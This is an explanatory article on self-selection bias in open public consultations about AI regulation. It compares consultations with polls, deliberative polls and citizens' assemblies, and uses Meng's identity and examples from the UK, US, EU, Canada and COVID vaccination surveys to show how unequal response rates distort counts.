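# Self-selection bias in open public consultations about AI risk and regulation

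## What an open consultation is and what it is compared with

An open consultation is a call for views that anyone may answer. Governments run most of them, usually while still working out a policy. In the United States, they often call a consultation a "request for information" or a "request for comment". People decide for themselves whether to answer, which survey researchers call self-selection, and their decision may depend a good deal on what they think. Self-selection does little harm when officials are looking for arguments, but it can badly mislead anyone who treats the responses as a measurement of public opinion.

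A British example shows how easily consultation respondents are mistaken for the public. In the winter of 2024–25 the UK government consulted on how copyright law should treat the training of AI models, and it later published the share of respondents who backed each of four options. The headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* goes on to say that "just 3% of the public agree with its stance". The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives that 3% as a share of the 10,112 responses submitted through an online form. Many came from people who earn their living from creative work, which officials said partly explained the result. The body of the TechRadar article refers more accurately to "public respondents".

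Most readers would take "the public" to mean something like all UK adults, roughly 55 million people. That group is the target population, which means everyone whose views the organisers, or the people quoting them, want to describe. Support for the government's option among all adults may have been higher or lower than 3%. We can't tell from the responses, because nobody asked the adults who never opened the form.

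### How a consultation on AI runs

The British call followed a common pattern. The government published a paper that set out the background, described the four options and named the government's preferred one. The paper contained 47 questions, according to *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence* (Wilkins, 2025). On the UK government's launch page, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, ministers invited "anyone with an interest in these issues" to send views and economic evidence within ten weeks. Respondents could fill in an online form or email the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright.

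After the deadline, about 80 officials and analysts read the responses, noting the themes in each answer and whether it leaned for or against the proposal. They did not use AI tools, because the government had promised that a human would read everything. The UK government published a short progress statement in December 2025 and then its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gave a final total of 11,520 responses. Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), departments should report back in this way, explaining what respondents sent in and how it informed the policy.

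American calls can be much looser. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) had no questionnaire. It listed twenty topics, from chips and data centres to risks, safety standards and export controls, and gave people a little over five weeks to send up to 15 pages by email or post, with one response per person or institution. NITRD, the federal office that handled the replies, posted 10,068 of them online after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Because a call like this collects free text, any percentages depend on how someone later sorts the replies into categories, as well as on who wrote in.

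For open consultations, the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for its officials, prescribes a questionnaire of at most ten pages that stays open for twelve weeks. It recommends an opening part that a non-specialist can answer and a more detailed part for experts. A factual summary should follow within eight weeks of closing, with a disclaimer that the responses are not a representative sample of the EU population. Markeviciute (2026) reported that when the Commission recently consulted on these rules, most of the 286 respondents urged it to keep its consultation tools strong. This is roughly what one would expect, since people who answer consultations are likely to value them.

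A consultation's deadline affects who replies. In October 2025, ISED, Canada's industry department, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, objected that short deadlines favour those with time and resources.

### Collecting arguments and measuring opinion

Officials use open consultations to gather information and to learn which policies respondents prefer, and they often do both in the same form. In the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, Question 26 asked what it would cost AI developers to meet new transparency rules, and Question 5 asked "Which option do you prefer and why?"

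For the question about costs, it hardly matters whether the respondents resemble the population. A single developer who has priced the work can supply the figure, and officials can check the reasoning and evidence behind it. A thousand more people repeating the figure would not make it more accurate. For the question about preferences, each person's reasons can also be useful on their own, but how to interpret the share who prefer an option depends heavily on who responded.

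American law leans towards treating consultation as a way to collect arguments. When a federal agency proposes a binding rule, which is a more formal procedure than a request for information, it must let people submit "data, views, or arguments" and must consider the relevant ones. In its *Commenter's Checklist*, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service advises the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, endorsed a colleague's warning against treating the comments for and against a rule as a plebiscite. His statement is attached to the ACUS recommendation *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), which itself leaves open how much weight, if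 any, agencies should give to the numbers.

The European Commission tells its staff that respondents to its consultations are "self-selecting", that advanced statistics on such data can mislead, and that anyone who needs representative views should use a survey such as Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll. It also advises against weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age or country. Weighting requires good information about both the population and the people who replied, which officials seldom have. In its summary of a 2018 consultation, *Stocktaking of the Commission's 'better regulation' approach*, the Commission warned that web consultations tilt towards the views of those who choose to respond.

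The two purposes are harder to separate than this guidance suggests. A collection of arguments can be incomplete if whole groups don't respond. The British government acknowledged that the users of AI who replied, among them researchers and museums, may not reflect the full range of sectors that use the technology, so some relevant arguments probably never reached it. A count of responses can also be informative if the target population is small. The Commission gives the example of a rule that affects one industry, where nearly every manufacturer may reply, though their responses can still be poor evidence about the country as a whole.

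Governments and journalists often confuse open consultations with measures of public opinion. The UK Cabinet Office (2025) lists obtaining "public opinion data" among the purposes of its consultations. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) addressed its invitation to "the American people". The full headline of BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* describes "a divided public", although the numbers came from submissions to the open call.

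The confusion is easier to make when the number of responses is large. The Consultation Institute's *Why response numbers don’t prove a consultation is fair* argues that 10,000 responses show only that 10,000 people were able to respond. This argument holds even though the institute sells advice on running consultations and so has an interest in presenting them as hard to do well.

### Why AI is a hard case

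Most people have had little reason to work out a position on AI policy. Political scientists explain this with "rational ignorance", the economist Anthony Downs's term for not studying a complicated question because doing so takes time and one person's opinion among millions changes nothing. The British form asked what transparency should apply to web crawlers, the programs that gather pages from the internet for uses such as AI training, and probably few adults had an answer ready.

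People hold general views about AI. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviewed mostly British research, including 14 representative surveys and nine deliberative exercises. It found fairly consistent attitudes across methods, such as worry about AI in decisions on welfare benefits and support for independent regulation with "teeth". But someone can want strong regulation and still have no idea whether copyright law should require a licence for every work or let creators opt out.

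For some groups the same questions bear directly on their income. An illustrator's pictures may end up in a training set, and a company that trains models may have to pay for them. The political scientist James Fishkin (2006) argues in *Strategies of Public Consultation* that willingness to take part in an open exercise varies with how strongly people feel and how well organised they are. That fits what happened in Britain, where most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries. Most of them opposed the government's option, while most respondents from the technology sector favoured either that option or a broader exception to copyright. The overall percentage therefore depended heavily on how many people from each side responded, and adults with no settled view barely figured in it.

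### Polls, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Fishkin sorts the alternatives by who takes part and what kind of opinion they express. Opinion is "raw" if people answer off the top of their heads, and "refined" if they have first weighed competing arguments with reasonably accurate information. The weakness of an open consultation is in who takes part, though it can contain very refined opinion, since some submissions come from people who have spent years on the subject.

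A random-sample poll addresses that weakness by drawing names, addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers the target population, so that each person has a known chance of being invited. People who care nothing about copyright are as likely to be invited as people who care intensely. Some may still refuse, and if they hold different views from those who answer, the poll has nonresponse bias, which is similar to the problem in open consultations but milder.

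Many commercial polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. The pollster may then fill a quota sample, taking respondents until the group matches the population on chosen traits such as age, sex and region. The group's opinions may still differ from the population's. Fishkin notes that analysts have partly blamed quota sampling for two famous polling failures, in the American presidential election of 1948 and the British general election of 1992. He also insists that weighting a group of volunteers is fundamentally different from approaching people first. The distinction matters particularly for AI because people who join online panels may well be more comfortable with technology than people who don't.

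Even a perfect sample can return raw opinion. The best-known demonstration comes from George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati, who asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975". As Fishkin recounts, large percentages offered a view, although the act did not exist. The Program for Public Consultation's *What is Public Consultation?* accordingly recommends standard polls for issues to which citizens have already given significant thought. (Confusingly, this organisation uses "public consultation" for surveys of representative samples, nearly the opposite of what governments mean by it.)

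Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to get refined opinion from a random sample. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes a procedure in which researchers first survey the sample and then invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and ask experts with opposing views the questions they have agreed on. At the end they answer the original questionnaire again. The main result is the change in their answers. At a South Korean event in 2011, for example, the share who wanted their country to possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Stanford presents such results as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. This assumes that people who give up a weekend are similar to people who would not.

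A citizens' assembly also gives people time to learn, but it ends with them writing recommendations. Organisers use a lottery to choose a small group that resembles the population, and its members hear evidence and deliberate over several sessions. Most assemblies use a two-step civic lottery. Organisers send invitations at random, often to thousands of households, and then draw members from those who volunteer, using quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. Self-selection occurs between the two draws, when invitees decide whether to volunteer.

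In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin raises two objections to citizens' juries, which are smaller than assemblies, with about 12 to 25 people. Groups of that size are too small to test statistically whether they were representative or whether their views changed, and the push for a joint verdict puts pressure on dissenters. Deliberative polls have a couple of hundred participants or more and collect opinions in confidential questionnaires instead. Fishkin is defending his own trademarked method, but his objection about size rests on ordinary statistics, and it applies less the larger an assembly is. Assembly members can also write a proposal that nobody had put to them, which a questionnaire doesn't allow.

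| Method | Who receives an invitation | Who decides to take part | What participants learn first | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone who hears of it | Each respondent, unprompted | Nothing beyond the consultation paper, if they read it | Arguments, evidence and counts of respondents |
| Random-sample poll | People whom the pollster draws by chance | Each invitee, by answering or refusing | Nothing beyond the wording of the questions | Counts that estimate opinion in the population |
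| Deliberative poll | A random sample that has answered a first survey | Each invitee, by giving up a weekend or declining | Balanced briefings, group discussion and answers from competing experts | Counts before and after, and so changes of view |
| Citizens' assembly | Households or people whom the organisers draw by chance | Volunteers come forward, then a second draw picks among them | Evidence from experts and others over several sessions | Written recommendations, usually with reasons |

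People can decline to take part in any of the four, but a pollster knows how many invitations went out and often knows something about the people who did not respond, such as where they live. In a deliberative poll, researchers can also compare the first-round answers of those who attended and those who declined. The organisers of an open consultation have no list of invitees, so they cannot calculate a response rate or find out how the people who did not respond would have answered.

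## How unequal response rates distort a count

The more readily one side responds to a consultation than the other, the further a count of responses departs from public opinion. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, half of whom support a proposal to let companies train AI models on copyrighted work without asking permission, and half of whom oppose it. If one in every 10,000 supporters and nine in every 10,000 opponents respond to a government consultation, the government receives 2,500 responses from supporters and 22,500 from opponents, so 90% of the 25,000 responses oppose the proposal.

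A difference in response rates of only eight people in every 10,000 made an even split in this country look nearly unanimous. Almost everyone on both sides stayed silent, including 99.91% of the opponents. The distortion arose without anyone lying, organising a campaign or responding twice.

### The response ratio

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the share of the population that holds a view, and suppose its holders respond *r* times as often as everyone else. If everyone else responds at some rate *a*, the holders respond at rate *r* × *a*. In a population of *N* people, the number of respondents who hold the view is then *N* × *p* × *r* × *a*, and the number who don't is *N* × (1 − *p*) × *a*. Dividing one number by the other cancels both *N* and *a*. If *q* is the share of respondents who hold the view, this leaves

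*q* / (1 − *q*) = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Self-selection multiplies the odds of opposition by the ratio of opponents' response rate to that of other adults. In the example, the odds of opposition are 1 to 1 among adults. Opponents respond nine times as often, so the odds among respondents are 9 to 1, meaning 90% of respondents are opposed. The table gives the reported share for other combinations.

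| True share holding the view | Holders respond twice as often | Five times as often | Nine times as often | Twenty times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 50% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% | 95% |

If people who hold a view are nine times as likely to respond as people who don't, a view held by one adult in ten can make up half the responses. More publicity doesn't correct the distortion if it raises both sides' response rates in proportion, because *a* cancels out of the formula. With ten times as many responses from each side, the government in the example would receive 250,000, and 90% would still be opposed.

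The organisers of an open consultation could use the formula to recover the true share if they knew *r*, but they don't. For example, 3% of respondents backed the British government's option on AI and copyright. That result is equally consistent with support among adults of about 3% if supporters were as likely to respond as everyone else, about 22% if everyone else was nine times as likely to respond, and about half if everyone else was 32 times as likely.

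### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derived a more general expression for the error that separates the effect of who responds from the effect of how many do.

Two numbers describe each adult in the example. *R* is 1 for those who respond and 0 for those who don't, and *G* is 1 for opponents and 0 for supporters. The average of *R* over the whole population is the fraction who respond, *f*, which is 25,000 out of 50 million, or 0.0005. The average of *G* is the true share of opponents, 0.5. *R* × *G* is 1 only for opponents who respond, so its average is 22,500 out of 50 million, or 0.00045. Dividing 0.00045 by 0.0005 gives 90%, the share of opponents the government sees among respondents.

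The error is this observed share minus the true one. Putting both over the same denominator turns it into

error = (average of *R* × *G* − average of *R* × average of *G*) / *f*

The part in brackets is the covariance of responding and opposing, a measure of how far the two go together. In the example it is 0.00045 − 0.00025 = 0.0002, and dividing by 0.0005 gives an error of 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A covariance always equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which measure how much each quantity varies. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting it and writing *ρ* for the correlation and *σ* for the standard deviation of *G* gives Meng's identity:

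error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

In the example, this is 0.0179 × 44.7 × 0.5 = 0.4. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for both random and self-selected samples, provided that people's recorded answers are accurate.

*ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and holding the view. In a random sample to which everyone replies, only chance can move it away from zero, and in a population of 50 million chance would typically leave it at around 0.00014. The value in the example, about 0.018, is more than 120 times as large. A correlation of 0.018 matters here, though most researchers would usually dismiss it as negligible, because when only one adult in 2,000 responds, responding can't correlate strongly with anything. Even if every respondent had been an opponent, the correlation would have been only 0.022.

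The term √((1 − *f*) / *f*) depends on the fraction of the population that responds. It is 44.7 in the example, 1 when half the population responds and zero when everyone does. The number of responses matters only relative to the size of the population, so 25,000 can be very few. For the same reason, a consultation can work as a count when the target population is small. Suppose a rule affects 200 firms, half of them in favour, and 160 reply. Even if all 40 silent firms were supporters, opponents would make up 62.5% of the replies, an error of 12.5 points.

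The last term, *σ*, measures how divided the population is. For a yes-or-no view it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.3 when one person in ten holds the view, and zero when everybody agrees, in which case it makes no difference who responds.

Organisers know *f*, and *σ* can't exceed 0.5, but they can't work out *ρ* from the responses alone. As Meng points out, everyone in the data has *R* equal to 1, so there is nobody to compare them with. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) review newer methods in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* and also conclude that the correlation can't be identified without outside information or modelling assumptions. Election researchers get outside information when the votes are counted, but there is no official record of what adults think of AI policy. The nearest substitute is to put the same question to people recruited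 in another way, as researchers did around GM Nation?, a 2003 British debate on genetically modified crops.

### Effective sample size

A large consultation can look precise and still be wrong, which Meng calls the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 25,000 responses, an analyst who applied the usual formula for a random sample would report 90% opposed, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The true figure of 50% is far outside that range, and more responses would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

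The effective sample size gives a more honest figure. It is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error as the data in hand, assuming that everyone in the random sample answers. For a random sample of *n* people from a large population, the expected squared error is about *σ*² / *n*. In the example *σ*² is 0.25, and the consultation's squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. (With this many responses, chance adds almost nothing to the error.) Setting 0.25 / *n* equal to 0.16 gives *n* = 1.6. In the terms of Meng's identity, the general formula is approximately

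effective sample size = *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*²

An official who asked one random adult and assumed the whole country agreed would be wrong by 50 points. Averaging the answers of two random adults would typically leave an error of about 35 points. The consultation's error of 40 points falls between these two.

If ten times as many people responded, in the same ratio between the two sides, the effective sample size would still be 1.6. The fraction responding would be ten times as large, but the correlation would rise from 0.018 to 0.057 and cancel the gain. The data defect correlation therefore depends on the overall response rate as well as on how differently the two sides behave, so comparing it between consultations of very different sizes can be misleading.

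Real surveys are usually less lopsided than this example, but their effective sample size can still be a small fraction of the number of respondents. Meng supposed that all the polls before the 2016 American presidential election together reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. Using a correlation with a magnitude of 0.005, close to what he had found for Trump voters in a large online survey that year, he calculated an effective sample size of about 400. Kawano and colleagues drew simulated opt-in samples of about 74,000 people from Californian census survey records, setting the bias to match errors documented in real opt-in surveys. The effective sample size was about 64 with a typical bias of about 6 points, about 255 in the favourable case and 7 in the worst.

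### A test on vaccination surveys

Large American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 could be checked against a known answer, which is rarely possible. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of first doses. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 per wave, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

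By May 2021 the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse by 14. The Axios–Ipsos poll was 4.2 points too high in mid-May, but over the whole period its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was less than 10. Because the CDC's count also had flaws, such as late reports from states, they repeated the calculation assuming the count was off by 5% and 10% in either direction, and found the same pattern.

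All three survey teams chose whom to invite, at least partly at random, so none of the surveys was an open consultation. The Facebook and Household Pulse teams also weighted their results. The surveys differed in whom they could reach and in what share of invitees replied. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and about 1% took part. The Census Bureau wrote to households for which it had an email address or mobile number, and 6–8% took part. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and had given tablets and internet access to members who had neither. About half of the panel members it invited answered, though they had already agreed to join a panel.

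A high response rate limits how much self-selection can distort a result. If a pollster invites 2,000 people at random, half of them opponents of a proposal, and 1,000 reply, a result of 90% opposed would require nine in ten opponents to answer but only one in ten supporters. In the invented consultation, a gap of 8 in 10,000 between the two sides' response rates produced the same result. Bradley and colleagues use Meng's identity to show that when invitations are random and bias enters only at the reply stage, the relevant population is the few thousand people invited rather than the whole country. Much of this protection disappears when only 1% or 2% of invitees reply, as in some polls on AI.

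Small samples can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the Indian version of the Facebook survey with a telephone poll of about 2,700 people. The median error was 39 points for the Facebook survey and 16 for the telephone poll, which is better but still poor.

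### The reply from the survey's designers

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two designers of the Facebook survey, responded to an earlier draft of the study. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy, but they objected to treating the data defect correlation as a general measure of survey quality.

One objection is that the correlation includes every kind of error, even false or confused answers, because Bradley and colleagues calculated it from the gap between each survey and the CDC count. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfect random sample in which an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be vaccinated. The calculated correlation would be large even though selection caused none of the error. False answers could have affected the comparison between surveys, because the Axios–Ipsos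 poll worded its question differently. It asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer, which may have put less pressure on unvaccinated people to say that they were vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their figure captures total error and that the wording may have contributed to the differences.

The correlation can also rise when people's willingness to respond stays the same. In Reinhart and Tibshirani's model, half the population responds at a rate of 2% and the other half at 0.5%, and people in the first half are twice as likely to have had the vaccine. When 20% of the first half has had it, the true national figure is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of the first half has had it, the true figure is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 percentage points to 12, although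 the response rates have not changed. The designers are right that this weakens any comparison of the correlation between different dates, and Bradley and colleagues make the same caveat.

More broadly, they argued that they had built the survey to detect changes and local outbreaks, not to measure national levels. In the model above, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate, so it would correctly show that vaccination had quadrupled. The real data partly support them. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the Facebook survey did in late March 2021, one of its weakest periods. Yang and colleagues, who had not designed the survey, found that its median effective sample size in the United States was 15 for the level of vaccination but about 10,000 for the week-to-week change.

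Bradley and colleagues nevertheless found that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This is compatible with the small weekly errors that Yang and colleagues found. The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, but errors of that size in the same direction would add up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks they studied.

Open consultations can seldom claim that their bias is steady enough to reveal changes in opinion. The Facebook survey put the same question to a new sample from the same pool every day, so its bias may have stayed fairly steady. A government usually consults only once on a given proposal. If it asks again a year later, the wording, the publicity and the groups urging people to respond will probably have changed, so the percentages may shift because the response ratio is different, even if opinion is the same.

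### Why weighting doesn't repair the count

One remedy is to weight the responses by age, region or another known trait. This works if people within each group are equally likely to respond whatever they think. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes this assumption as response being independent of the outcome within groups.

Suppose the invented country has 25 million younger adults, 60% of whom oppose the proposal, and 25 million older adults, 40% of whom oppose it. The country as a whole is still evenly split. Two response patterns would each produce 25,000 responses. In the first, only age affects who responds: nine in 10,000 younger adults and one in 10,000 older adults do, whatever their opinion. In the second, only opinion affects who responds, at the same rates used so far.

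| | Response depends only on age | Response depends only on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from younger adults | 22,500, of which 60% opposed | 14,500, of which 93.1% opposed |
| Responses from older adults | 2,500, of which 40% opposed | 10,500, of which 85.7% opposed |
| Opposed, before weighting | 58% | 90% |
| Opposed, after weighting by age | 50% | 89.4% |
| Opposed in the population | 50% | 50% |

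Weighting by age makes each age group count for half the total. When age drives response, this recovers the right answer exactly. When opinion drives response, it removes 0.6 points of a 40-point error, because opponents are heavily over-represented in both age groups. Weighting by region would fail for the same reason. If the sample already matched the population on every trait the organisers had measured, the weights would all equal 1 and the error would remain.

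Weighting responses by opinion would correct the bias, but the organisers would first need to know what share of the population opposes the proposal, which is what they were trying to find out. *Modern Polling*, the opening chapter of the political scientist Michael Bailey's book *Polling at a Crossroads*, describes two ways this kind of bias can arise. The opinion may itself prompt people to respond, as when a bad experience leads a customer to fill in a satisfaction survey. Or an unmeasured factor, such as trust in institutions, may affect both the opinion and the willingness to respond. In a consultation on AI, an analyst could infer very little about an illustrator's opinion or willingness to respond from their age and region.

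The vaccination surveys show the same limits in practice. Household Pulse weighted its responses by education and race, among other traits, and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's cruder weighting. The poll's error grew by 1 point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. The choice of weights therefore doesn't explain most of the difference between the two, and Bradley and colleagues emphasize how Ipsos recruited its panel.

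Choosing respondents in advance to match the population has a similar weakness. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a 60,000-person survey on the 2024 American presidential election. Its organisers had picked people from an online pool to resemble American adults on traits such as gender and race, but Trump voters were still under-represented. The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state, including Texas, where 4,222 people took part. Those figures probably overstate the problem, since Chooi compared all respondents, including people who did not vote, with the votes cast. Among confirmed voters, the correlation between taking part and voting for Trump was about a third smaller but still negative.

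Chooi then corrected the 2024 estimates with the average correlation from the 2016 survey, and the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because Trump had run before and the bias in the 2016 survey could be measured against the actual result. An analyst studying a new question about AI has no earlier result to use for such a correction.

Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models*, offers a method that needs no earlier result. The pollster tries harder to get answers from a random subset of invitees, for instance by paying them. Because the subset is random, its members should hold the same opinions on average as the other invitees. If the two groups' answers differ, willingness to respond probably depends on opinion, and a model can estimate by how much. In a 2019 national survey, this method put Trump's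 support in the Midwest 10 points higher than ordinary weighting did. The estimate assumes that the extra effort works equally well on people of every opinion, and Bailey had no true figure to check it against. An open consultation can't use the method in this form because its organisers have no list of invitees to divide at random.

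## Who responds to consultations on AI

Most consultation records give a name or an affiliation for each response, so researchers can at least sort respondents into broad groups. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, did this for three government calls. Australia had published a discussion paper on responsible AI, and Colombia a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked about open model weights. (Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model.)

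| Number of responses | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities, think tanks and researchers | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Trade associations | 30 | 9 | no separate category |
| Government bodies and officials | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |
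| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Time allowed | about nine weeks | about five weeks | nine days |

Individuals sent 74% of the American responses and 36% of the Australian ones. The Australian shares cover only published submissions, and the government kept 63 of the 510 it received confidential. If all 63 had come from companies, the companies' share would rise from 24% to 33%.

Colombia's figures are hard to compare with the other two because they are based on the sector respondents said they worked in. A professor who wrote in a private capacity would count as an academic in Colombia but probably as an individual in the United States. In Colombia, 57.5% of respondents said they worked in academia, and few people from outside universities, companies and government took part. Nearly 80% of respondents listed education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise.

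Aaronson and Moreno attribute much of the difference between the countries to how each government publicised its call. The Colombian ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media five days before the deadline. NTIA's head announced the American call in speeches at Washington think tanks, and the agency did little other outreach. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

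Besides taking written submissions, Australian officials held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables with a combined attendance of 549, more than the number of submissions. They released no details of who attended. During the consultation, a Royal Commission published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to respond. If so, a consultation held a year earlier might have attracted different people even with the same publicity.

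A consultation can draw many individual respondents without reaching the general public. Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders with a stake in the issue, although three-quarters of them were individuals. This description is plausible, since few people without a technical or professional interest would read a government notice about model weights, but it is hard to check. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and some of those gave only an occupation, such as "artist" or "systems engineer". The anonymous respondents strongly favoured open-source AI, but it is impossible to tell from the record whether they were hobbyists, employees of AI companies or people with no connection to the industry.

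### The American AI Action Plan

The 2025 call for views on an American AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from companies, non-profits, universities, state and local governments and other organisations. Individuals sent more than 9,000, over 90% of the total.

The call listed twenty topics, but according to the IAPP, almost all the individuals wrote about copyright, specifically the risk that training AI models infringes it. Some of this uniformity may come from template responses, which are submissions based on text that an organisation wrote and distributed. Organisations wrote about copyright too, but also about data centres, energy, AI education, privacy law and technical standards. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using software to identify the topics in the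 submissions. Individuals worried about the effect of AI on people's lives, while other respondents concentrated on how the technology should develop.

The most common concern in the whole collection depends on whether an analyst counts documents or looks at organisations separately. Individuals sent twelve responses for every one from an organisation, so a simple count mostly reflects individuals' concerns. It also gives a 50-page submission from a university association the same weight as a paragraph from an illustrator. An analyst who reads only the organisations' submissions, as the IAPP mainly did, finds a broader set of topics but leaves out over nine-tenths of the respondents.

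Broad category names can also obscure who responded. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the responses into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", and discarded another 485. Their "Civil Society" category includes individuals, non-profits and universities, but also trade associations, governments and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase. Most of these respondents must be individuals, given the IAPP's count, but the 45 responses that Carvão and colleagues read closely all came from organisations. Their finding that civil society wants accountability and democratic safeguards relies heavily on 11 universities, professional bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks, whose concerns may differ from those of 9,000 people writing about copyright.

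Carvão and colleagues also call the responses "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but the responses can't support that description. About one American adult in 26,000 responded, and it would be very surprising if nearly all adults brought up copyright when asked what they wanted from AI policy.

### Companies and other organisations in the EU

The mix of respondents matters more if companies and other organisations want different things. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) compared what businesses and their associations wanted with what other organisations, such as campaign groups and research institutes, wanted. They used 505 submissions from non-state organisations based in the EU to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act.

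The researchers expected businesses, which exist to make a profit, to give more weight to innovation, and other groups to give more weight to protecting people from harm. As expected, businesses were less concerned about AI and wanted laxer rules, though every type of organisation expressed concern and supported some mandatory requirements. The gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The level of support for strict rules in a European consultation therefore depends on both how many companies respond and where they are based.

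The businesses in the sample had also selected themselves. A company selling AI systems had much more reason to write to the Commission than a bakery that uses AI to plan its deliveries. Tallberg and colleagues set out to study organisations that try to influence EU policy, and their results are good evidence about those organisations but weaker evidence about European businesses in general.

### Canada's 2025 consultation

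More detail is available on the Canadian consultation of October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents, the most in the department's history. Of these, 83% responded as individuals and about 17% on behalf of an organisation. Asked what kind of respondent they were, 52% chose "interested Canadian", 19% business representative and 13% academic or researcher. Smaller numbers came from government, industry associations, the legal profession and elsewhere. Business representatives and academics alone made up 32%, almost twice the share who responded for an organisation, so many of the "individuals" evidently had a professional connection to the subject.

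The form had 26 questions, and ISED received about 64,600 answers, or fewer than six per person. A summary of views on security or infrastructure therefore covers only the respondents who chose to answer those questions, and they may have differed from the people who answered the questions on education.

ISED reports that 35% of respondents who named a sector worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. That is about seven times the technology sector's share of Canadian workers, which is very roughly one in twenty, depending on the definition. But the 35% may mostly describe organisations rather than individual workers. Respondents were asked which sector "your organization" belonged to, and only 1,860 named one, close to the 1,900 or so who responded on behalf of an organisation. They could also choose several sectors, and the counts for the 17 listed sectors add up to 2,773.

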